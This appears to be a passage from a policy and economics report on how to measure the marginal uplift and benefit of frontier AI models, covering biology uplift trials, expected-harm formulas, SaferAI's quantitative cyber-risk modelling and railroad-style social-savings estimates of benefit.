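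Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about who can get expert knowledge, while Active Site's are better evidence about who could have used it in mid-2025. The knowledge has become easier to get since then. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 58 per cent by itself on an updated version of the virology test, twice the score of novices using the 2025 models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with a model that strong, so the benefit to novices doing laboratory work could be much larger now or still quite small.

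### Trials run by AI companies

AI companies have run several of their own trials, most of which assessed written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers but listed only one trial, by Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older GPT-4 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

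| Model tested | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early 2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet only | Gains of less than one point in ten, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Internet only | "Notable uplift", according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Scores 1.97 times as high |
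| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 biologists with doctorates | Internet only | 0.64 of the available score, against 0.37 |
| Beam (2026) | Novices | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | No material uplift, according to Reflection |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Panels of experts | The experts' own judgement | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 in biology |

Except for Reflection, every company with a control group, including Amazon, compared its model with using no AI. In early 2024, that was a reasonable estimate of what people would otherwise use, but by 2026 the comparison overstated what one more release would add.

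The first of Anthropic's trials was part of the evidence behind the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. It had eight to ten people in each group, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution, which seems right when the possible harm is so large.

Anthropic has also used "uplift" with different baselines within a few weeks. In August 2026, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described significant uplift as giving a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* defined uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it. A model exactly as capable as a rival's would provide no uplift under the August definition but could provide a great deal under the September one.

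The newest evidence, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, comes from expert ratings rather than a trial with a control group. (The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.) Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is comparable to a world-leading expert. The scale therefore uses several baselines, and each expert has to imagine what the alternative would have provided.

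The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of the three chemists, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. An average of three ratings that differ this much is not very informative. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, points out that the whole exercise may have involved fewer than ten experts.

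Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. It took the more cautious view on known weapons, and treats the model as able to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had likewise judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not help well-resourced groups make novel weapons, or give novices enough help to make them.

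### Do experts matter more than novices?

Some biosecurity writers think most of these trials should study experts instead of novices. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If companies wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers also often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

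The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause a mass killing with a virus if they could. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates, that makes about 300 such novices and 0.2 such experts. If AI took every such expert from no chance of success to certain success, it would add 0.2 successful attacks, the same number as if it raised each such novice's chance by one in 1,500.

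This calculation depends on experts and novices being equally likely to want to attack, and on their attacks doing equal damage. It also leaves out the large group in between, such as people with a biology degree who lack one or two specialised skills. They may be the most worrying group, since they far outnumber experts and could use a model's advice better than beginners could.

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that experts gain more from AI than novices. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained over three times as many points in accuracy as students, although neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trial, trained biologists nearly doubled their scores on a task about reconstructing a virus. The 33 biologists in the Claude Mythos Preview trial also improved significantly, but graders considered none of their plans fully workable. The only clear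 exception is a 2025 study in which Kevin Esvelt asked biologists to predict the consequences of creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because some believed false statements from the models. These biologists were new to the subject, so expertise may protect people from a model's mistakes only within their own specialty.

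The tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 support the same conclusion. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. Anthropic's science fellows, who were not weapons experts, produced designs that reviewers rated only marginally feasible.

But AI may also make specialists less necessary. In another exercise in the same system card, five teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure, and graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.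 Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much AI added, and five teams are too few to show that the gap between generalists and specialists has closed.

Real cases so far involve trained people. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts in 2026 after researchers used its models for work that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon. Such work often has legitimate uses, so the researchers may not have intended harm. A company may also spot a researcher who asks detailed technical questions more easily than a novice who asks vague ones.

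No published trial appears to have tested whether AI helps experts in a laboratory. Recruiting them is expensive, and they differ so much in experience that two small groups might not be comparable. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This design compares each person mainly with themselves, so it would need far fewer people than Active Site's trial did. Researchers would still need two equally difficult tasks, and would have to ensure that what people learned from the first did not help them with the second.

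## From measured uplift to expected harm

The biology trials measured how often people succeed at a task with and without AI. That is only one of the three factors in expected harm:

Expected harm = N × p × D

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. With 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the baseline, the difference between the two is

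Marginal risk = N₁p₁D₁ − N₀p₀D₀

An uplift trial helps estimate p₀ and p₁ but not N, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

### Induced attempts

If a model changes only the chance of success, marginal risk is (p₁ − p₀) × N × D. This has the same form as the social savings formula, with the rise in the success rate in place of the fall in the price of freight, and the number of attempts in place of the quantity shipped.

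But the number of attempts may change too. Someone who wouldn't spend a year on a plan with a 1 per cent chance of working might spend a month on one with a 3 per cent chance. Attempts that happen only because a system made them easier or cheaper are induced attempts. If the damage per success stays the same, the number of added successes is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₁(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₀

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left, because the N₁p₀ terms cancel. The term N₁(p₁ − p₀) is the railroad calculation, which uses the later quantity throughout. It leaves out (N₁ − N₀)p₀, which is positive whenever attempts rise, so it understates the added harm in those cases.

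Suppose that without the model there would be 10 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and that with the model there would be 20, each with a 3 per cent chance.

| Assumption about attempts | Calculation | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 10 × (3% − 1%) | 0.20 |
| Fixed at 20 | 20 × (3% − 1%) | 0.40 |
| Rise from 10 to 20 | 20 × 3% − 10 × 1% | 0.50 |

An analyst who multiplied the uplift from a trial by the historical number of attacks would get 0.20 and miss 60 per cent of the added harm.

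For railroads, holding the quantity fixed causes the opposite error. It overstates the benefit, because people who ship only at the new, lower price gain less than the full fall in price. But when somebody tries an attack only because it has become easy, the victim loses as much as any other victim.

The figure of 0.50 assumes that the ten extra attackers are as skilled as the original ten. They may well be less skilled, since they wouldn't have tried without the model. If their success rate with the model is q, the number of added successes is N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)q, which is 0.30 if q is 1 per cent and 0.40 if it is 2 per cent. If q is below 2 per cent, fixing attempts at 20 overestimates the added successes instead of underestimating them. Fixing attempts at 10 underestimates them if q is above zero.

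The example also assumes that the extra attackers would otherwise have done no harm. If some of them would have built a bomb instead, the analyst should subtract the harm those bombs would have done. The number of attempts could also fall, for example if people who ask a chatbot for help with an attack often get caught.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit GovAI, works through the full conversion from uplift to expected harm for one threat, that of individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to start an epidemic. It uses a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1 to 11 per cent. The AI also helps them plan an attack. Active Site's actual trial of mid-2025 models found no clear gain on its core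 tasks.

| | Baseline | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The marginal risk is therefore about 12,000 deaths a year, before accounting for any safeguards. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no biology doctorate. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are the most likely to try such a thing, at about 0.3 per million each year, and that other science graduates are a tenth as likely.

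The estimate includes induced attempts. Righetti assumes that more people will try to make a virus if they are more likely to succeed, and so doubles the rate of attempts among graduates without a biology doctorate and among people without a science degree. Without the doubling, those two groups would add half as much to the risk in the AI scenario. The doubling is a guess, and even the starting rate for graduates could be ten times too high or too low.

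The estimate of 14,000 deaths depends on the trial result and on two assumptions about groups the imagined trial does not test. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the success rate of biologists with doctorates and multiplies that of people without science degrees by ten. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stay below 10,000.

The 90 per cent interval for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year with the AI, up from 2,000 without it. These estimates give the result some support, but the reviewers had seen the report's answer and may have stayed close to it.

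### Steps the model does not help with

An attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose a criminal has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a company's network, a 10 per cent chance of then spreading through it, and a 50 per cent chance of then locking the files for ransom. The chance of overall success is

20% × 10% × 50% = 1%

Suppose an attacker must break into a network, spread through it and lock the files, and has a 5 per cent chance of completing the last two steps after breaking in. If a model raises the chance of breaking in from 20 to 60 per cent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Both chances triple, but a gain of 40 percentage points on one step adds only two points overall. Even a model that made breaking in certain would raise overall success only to 5 per cent. If spreading were impossible,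 help with breaking in would add no successful attacks.

Attackers fail most often at spreading, so that step is the bottleneck. A bottleneck keeps the risk low only while AI can't help attackers get past it. If the next model also tripled the chance of spreading, overall success would rise from 3 to 9 per cent. A company that tested each step separately and found the same modest uplift on both might not notice that the two gains multiply.

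The multiplication works only if each probability describes people who have already completed the earlier steps. Experts and forecasters pointed out to Righetti that someone who has made a virus is probably unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely than most people to complete the rest of an attack. Active Site's participants showed the same pattern. An analyst who multiplies success rates for the general population will tend to underestimate the risk.

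Attackers may also have a way around a difficult step. If a criminal can try two unrelated ways into a network, with 20 and 30 per cent chances of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44 per cent. If trying either one would give the criminal away and rule out the other, the best available chance is 30 per cent. A trial that tests only one route can miss a model's main effect, which may be to make another route practical.

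### Defenders with the same model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for a defender, who may fix it first. If defenders with the model stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the number of added successes becomes

N₁p₁(1 − d) − N₀p₀

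With 20 attempts and a 3 per cent chance of success, defenders would have to stop five-sixths of those attacks to eliminate the added harm. If the number of attempts had stayed at 10, stopping two-thirds would be enough. Induced attempts therefore make the added harm harder to cancel, even when each attack is no more likely to work.

How much defenders achieve also depends on how quickly they act. A small power company may take longer than a criminal gang to adopt a new model, and finding a flaw doesn't help until somebody installs the fix. The same release could increase harm in its first months and reduce it later, so the estimate has to cover a stated period.

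### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a research organisation, made one of the first attempts to put numbers on all these factors for a range of cyberattacks. Under its method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, modellers:

1. choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack;
2. split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a success;
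3. estimate these factors without AI;
4. choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI could change each factor;
5. ask experts to estimate each factor for AI at several levels of benchmark performance;
6. combine the estimates by simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to spying operations by the most capable states. It measures harm as economic damage in dollars per year.

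The baseline assumes that attackers either have no AI or have AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task. Most of the data come from before 2024, so this is a pre-AI baseline. The comparison scenario assumes that all attackers use AI without effective safeguards and that defenders do nothing differently. The difference between the two is an estimate of how much AI as a whole could help attackers, and it would greatly overstate what one more release adds. But the method links benchmark scores to harm in dollars, so an analyst could instead use the score of the best model already available as the baseline.

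Even the baseline, the total damage cybercrime does, is partly guesswork, because criminals don't report their failed attacks and companies often hide attacks or never notice them. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates this total, which is needed to convert a percentage increase into dollars.

SaferAI tested whether its reviewers would catch bad numbers by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities in one baseline model, along with the reasons given for them. The expert who reviewed the model objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three changed probabilities.

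### How experts and a language model made the estimates

Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI that could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

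This takes a lot of work. One scenario needed about 50 estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, but only nine accepted, and those nine worked on just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

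Murray and colleagues compared the language model's estimates with the humans' on the ransomware scenario. The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues think the model may have underestimated the total in the other scenarios too.

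The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is a serious problem because uplift trials can improve estimates of the probabilities but not of how many people will attack. One expert also estimated that one factor would be about a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently without having noticed the baseline.

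### The simulation

The simulation turns each answer into a range of possible values with a probability for each. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a year's expected damage. Repeating this many times gives an average and a measure of its uncertainty.

For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the average of the range is

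(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If the limits are 10 and 90 and the best guess is 20, the average is 30, because the upper limit is so far from the best guess. If someone later gives the same best guess with limits of 15 and 25, the average falls by a third, to 20. Something similar happened in the study. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, so some factors appeared to fall when attackers got AI.

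The simulation counts induced attempts on average, because the experts estimate how many people would attack with AI. But it doesn't directly link the number of attackers to the chance of success, another weakness, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful, with 30 attempts and a 5 per cent chance of success for each, or nearly useless, with 10 attempts and a 1 per cent chance for each. The expected number of successes is the average of 1.5 and 0.1, or 0.8. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 20, by the average chance, 3 per cent, gives only 0.6. Using one expert's answers at a time preserves some of the link, since an expert who expects AI to be useful may give high values for both, but it misses the link within each expert's uncertainty.

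### What the cyber estimates found

Murray and colleagues divide the increase in risk into multipliers. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, or N₁/N₀. Efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the chance of success, or p₁/p₀. In the earlier example these are 2 and 3, so expected harm is six times as high if the damage per success stays the same.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalized emails and gather information about victims. More capable attackers did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated risks would be considerably higher still.

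The results for data theft with purchased passwords show why a risk estimate should include the number of attempts as well as the success rate. AI did not raise the chance that such an attack would succeed, but this scenario had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, and its total risk went up.

Estimated risk fell below the baseline in two scenarios: spying by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That could be true, but skilled attackers could stop using a tool that didn't help them. The narrower ranges also pushed both estimates down, so these results are weak evidence that AI made anyone safer.

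In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher permissions on a computer than at spreading to other computers. With late-2025 AI, they failed more often at spreading. A company that used the estimates without AI to decide where to strengthen its defences might therefore have protected the wrong step.

Murray and colleagues chart the multipliers with error bars and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the scenario with human experts, the average simulated result was higher than three-quarters of the results, so a minority of very high estimates produced much of the expected harm. The damage from real attacks is probably even more skewed. The experts gave ranges for average damage, which makes it easy to overlook a rare attack that costs thousands of times more than usual. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled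 Computer Worms* separately models one such danger, self-spreading programs that destroy data, such as NotPetya.

### How much rests on judgement

Nearly all of the uplift in the cyber estimates is based on judgement, and in eight of the nine scenarios it is mainly a language model's judgement. The formula and the simulation make the assumptions consistent and show how they combine, but they can't make a guess about the number of attackers more accurate.

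A commenter on SaferAI's summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, argued that it would be better to show experts a new model and ask them directly how much damage it will do. The experts could then consider that attacks may multiply once they become profitable and that defenders will spend more when losses mount. The commenter added that if experts agree on the small questions but disagree about the total, the formula merely hides their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining different scenarios.

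The commenter seems right about the total, because leaving out the defenders' response could change the answer by more than any refinement of the individual steps would. But a company can't tell from a single figure for total damage which step to defend, and nobody can check the reasoning behind the figure. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct one to find where its model is unrealistic, which would be a good test.

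Better data could also replace some of the guesses. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with human participants that RAND researchers have since run. Trials like this can improve estimates of success on particular steps, though nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic one.

SaferAI had not yet checked its estimates against real incidents when it published them. One of its ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out noticeably more attacks in which it both steals and locks a victim's data. Security companies could test this prediction, but even if attacks do increase, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI, because criminals and defenders change their methods every year.

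## Estimating the benefit a model adds

SaferAI estimates cyber harm in dollars. If an analyst can also estimate a model's benefit in dollars, a developer can compare the two. Fogel's railroad formula gives a first estimate of the benefit.

Suppose people use a frontier model for a million tasks a year, such as checking contracts, at $10 each. The same task would cost $100 with a human expert and $12 with an open-weight model. These prices are invented.

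| What people would use instead | Social saving | Rise in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert at $100 | $90 million | $23 million |
| An open-weight model at $12 | $2 million | $1.8 million |

The social saving is the difference in price times a million tasks. The last column corrects for people buying fewer tasks at a higher price, as in the railroad estimates. With an elasticity of −1, they spend $10 million in total whatever the price, and the rise in surplus is $10 million × ln(old price ÷ new price). They would buy only 100,000 tasks from experts but about 833,000 from the open-weight model, so the correction is large for the expert baseline and small for the open-weight one.

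People gain about $21 million of the $23 million from having the open-weight model instead of experts. They would keep that gain even if the developer never released the frontier model.

However, some users might not switch to the open-weight model. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites March 2026 polling in which fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who used AI used open models. If they lost their first choice, more would presumably use open models, and others would move to a rival's closed model. But if a tenth of the demand in the example went back to experts, the frontier model would add $3.9 million of consumer surplus instead of $1.8 million, so a small group with poor alternatives can account for more than half of the benefit.

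The formula also uses prices instead of costs. If the developer spends $15 on each task it sells for $10, customers still save $2 million compared with the open-weight model, but investors lose $5 million. Society is then $3 million worse off, assuming the open-weight model really costs $12 per task to run.

### Why AI investment is not the social saving

Total factor productivity is the amount of output an economy or industry gets from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, shows that in a closed, competitive economy the social saving is equivalent to a rise in this productivity:

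Social saving ÷ national income = proportional rise in the industry's productivity × industry revenue ÷ national income

In the example, the same money buys 20 per cent more tasks at $10 than at $12. The social saving is 20 per cent of the industry's $10 million revenue, or $2 million.

In growth accounting, economists divide the growth of output into the parts that come from more labour, more capital and higher productivity, and they usually credit a new technology with both its capital and its productivity gains. Fogel's method leaves out the capital part because, without railroads, investors could have earned a normal return on something else.

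Estimates for information technology show how much this matters. By growth accounting, it added 1.29 percentage points a year to American growth in 1995–2000, of which 0.86 came from capital. Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker estimated the gain to users, which Crafts treats as a social saving, at 0.59 points a year for 1992–99. The periods differ, but the growth accounting figure for 1990–95 was also higher than their estimate, at 0.71.

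The gap was far larger for Ireland, at 3.82 points in 1995–2000 against 0.39. Ireland made computer equipment mainly for export, so when the equipment's price fell, much of the benefit went to foreign buyers. Likewise, a country can gain a lot from AI without building any data centres, and the benefits of those it does build can go mostly to people abroad.

AI companies' profits are no better a measure of benefit. Crafts cites an estimate that British railway investment returned about 15 per cent a year to society but only about 5 per cent to investors, largely because competition kept prices down.

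Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. This spending on data centres, power systems and chips belongs on the cost side of the formula. If developers need more expensive data centres to perform the same million tasks, the extra investment reduces the social saving.

Investment can also displace other activity. Fortune (2025) reported that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and the economist Jason Furman guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what the boom added.

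In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) later simulated an American economy without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent because the country imported most of the equipment. Furman warns in *What If?*, which explains the simulations, that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses. Even with a perfect model, the estimate would not be the social saving, because it covers the effect of extra spending and leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

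Those gains are hard to find in national statistics. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines were working, grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026. Carollo and colleagues also think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. This is some evidence against a very large social saving by that date. But other changes could easily hide a gain of a few tenths of a per cent, and national figures can't show what any one model added.

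### Evidence that compares AI with no AI

In its best-known trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers thought AI was making them faster. The tools have since improved so much that the result is now mainly useful as a warning against trusting self-reported gains.

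The follow-up, which METR (2026) described in February, began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. The no-AI baseline is becoming hard to observe because fewer people are willing to work without AI, even for $50 an hour.

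Using AI may also make people worse at working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants who lost access to AI after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

If people solve 75 per cent of problems with AI, 50 per cent after losing it, and 60 per cent if they have never used it, then withdrawing AI lowers their score by 25 percentage points, but AI has added only 15 points compared with a world that never had it. Fogel faced a similar problem in estimating the benefit of railroads, because the waterways of 1890 had already lost decades of business to them. The right number depends on whether the question is about withdrawing a model or never releasing it.

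In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared consultants who were given ChatGPT and some training with two baselines, consultants without ChatGPT and expert data scientists. The trial had 573 participants and used data science tasks outside the consultants' skills. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it on three tasks, but they did not match the data scientists. A firm with no data scientists would therefore gain from ChatGPT, while a firm that already had some might get worse work by giving the tasks to consultants.

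Surveys also usually ask people to imagine working without AI. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Value also differs from speed, since people who work twice as fast may spend the time they save on less important tasks.

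Another approach is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product. This method can also value free products, which have no price to put into Fogel's formula. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used it to estimate that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. But their estimate covers the loss of all generative AI. Someone who would want $100 to go without any chatbot for a month might accept $5 to switch to a rival, so crediting every company with the full $100 would count the same benefit several times.

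### Evidence that compares one model with another

The most relevant trials for a decision about one release give both groups an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

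If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, Fable 5 saved about $360 on this task, not counting any difference in what the models cost to run. The design also avoids much of the recruitment problem in METR's earlier trials, because nobody has to work without AI. But the study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, and the baseline, Opus 4.6, was an older model from the same company. If the participants would otherwise have used a better model from a rival, Fable 5 added less benefit than this estimate.

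*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, Epoch AI, 2026) compared six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. An analyst who compared the price of a model's work with an employee's salary would therefore have been comparing work of different quality.

### Quality and new products

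One way to account for quality is to add the cost of mistakes to the price. Suppose each mistake costs $200, and the expert errs on 1 per cent of tasks, the frontier model on 3 per cent and the open-weight model on 5 per cent.

| | Price | Cost of mistakes | Full cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $100 | $2 | $102 |
| Open-weight model | $12 | $10 | $22 |
| Frontier model | $10 | $6 | $16 |

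The frontier model's social saving over the expert falls from $90 million to $86 million, while its saving over the open-weight model rises from $2 million to $6 million. When two models cost nearly the same, a small difference in quality can be worth more than the difference in price, which is a good reason to run trials like METR's pilot instead of comparing price lists.

Some products have no earlier equivalent. Crafts points out that rail passengers often paid more than they would have for the older form of transport, because they wanted to travel faster. Judged on price alone, they seemed worse off, even though they had chosen to go by rail. An AI tutor that answers a child at midnight may also be a new product, since there was never a price for a human tutor who did that.

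Crafts cites a shortcut by Jerry Hausman, who valued new telephone services such as voice messaging. The value of a new product is roughly

Value to users = 0.5 × revenue ÷ price elasticity

where the elasticity, written without its minus sign, is for a change in that product's price alone. A model with $10 million in revenue is worth about $5 million to its users if the elasticity is 1, and about $1 million if it is 5. Customers leave more readily when a rival is nearly as good, so the elasticity already reflects the alternatives. An analyst could estimate it from sales after price changes, though this works badly if rivals change their prices or release new models at the same time.

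### Spillovers and bottlenecks

As with the railroads, the formula also leaves out spillovers, such as society's extra gain when firms with market power expand. Crafts cites an estimate that leaving out this gain made the usual measure of transport benefits in Britain in the late 1990s about 10 per cent too low. Simulations that also included the gains from firms clustering raised the total by up to 50 per cent.

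An extra 50 per cent would raise the $2 million saving to only $3 million, a much smaller change than switching to the expert baseline. But Hornbeck and Rotemberg found much larger spillovers from the railroads. They think the market distortions behind those gains are generally larger today, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* (2023). A railroad multiplier doesn't necessarily apply to AI, though, because a model might mostly help firms that are already efficient.

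Bottlenecks have the opposite effect. A tool that speeds up one part of a job may leave people waiting for another. An analysis that METR (2026) published in July gives a formula for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the increase in total output, β is the share of time they spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster they now code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. At σ = 0, every project needs the two in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the formula becomes g^β. These are the results for someone who used to spend half their time coding:

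| σ | Output if coding is 3 times faster | Output if coding is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 5.5 times |

METR tests a range of values for σ because nobody knows the right one for AI research. The uncertainty matters more as the tools improve. The highest result in the table is a third larger than the lowest when coding is three times faster, and three times the lowest when coding is ten times faster.

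Data from companies suggest that bottlenecks occur in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive at coding, but software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but releases of new software did not increase as much.

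Multiplying the hours developers save on coding by their hourly wages gives the value of the time saved, which could be well above the value of any extra software. The gap may narrow if firms assign more people to review code or if AI speeds up reviews too.

### Finding software flaws

Defensive uses are benefits too, but their value depends on what attackers can do. Suppose a frontier model finds 100 serious flaws in widely used software and engineers fix them all. If attackers had the same model, each unfixed flaw would cause an expected $50,000 of damage a year, so the benefit appears to be $5 million a year.

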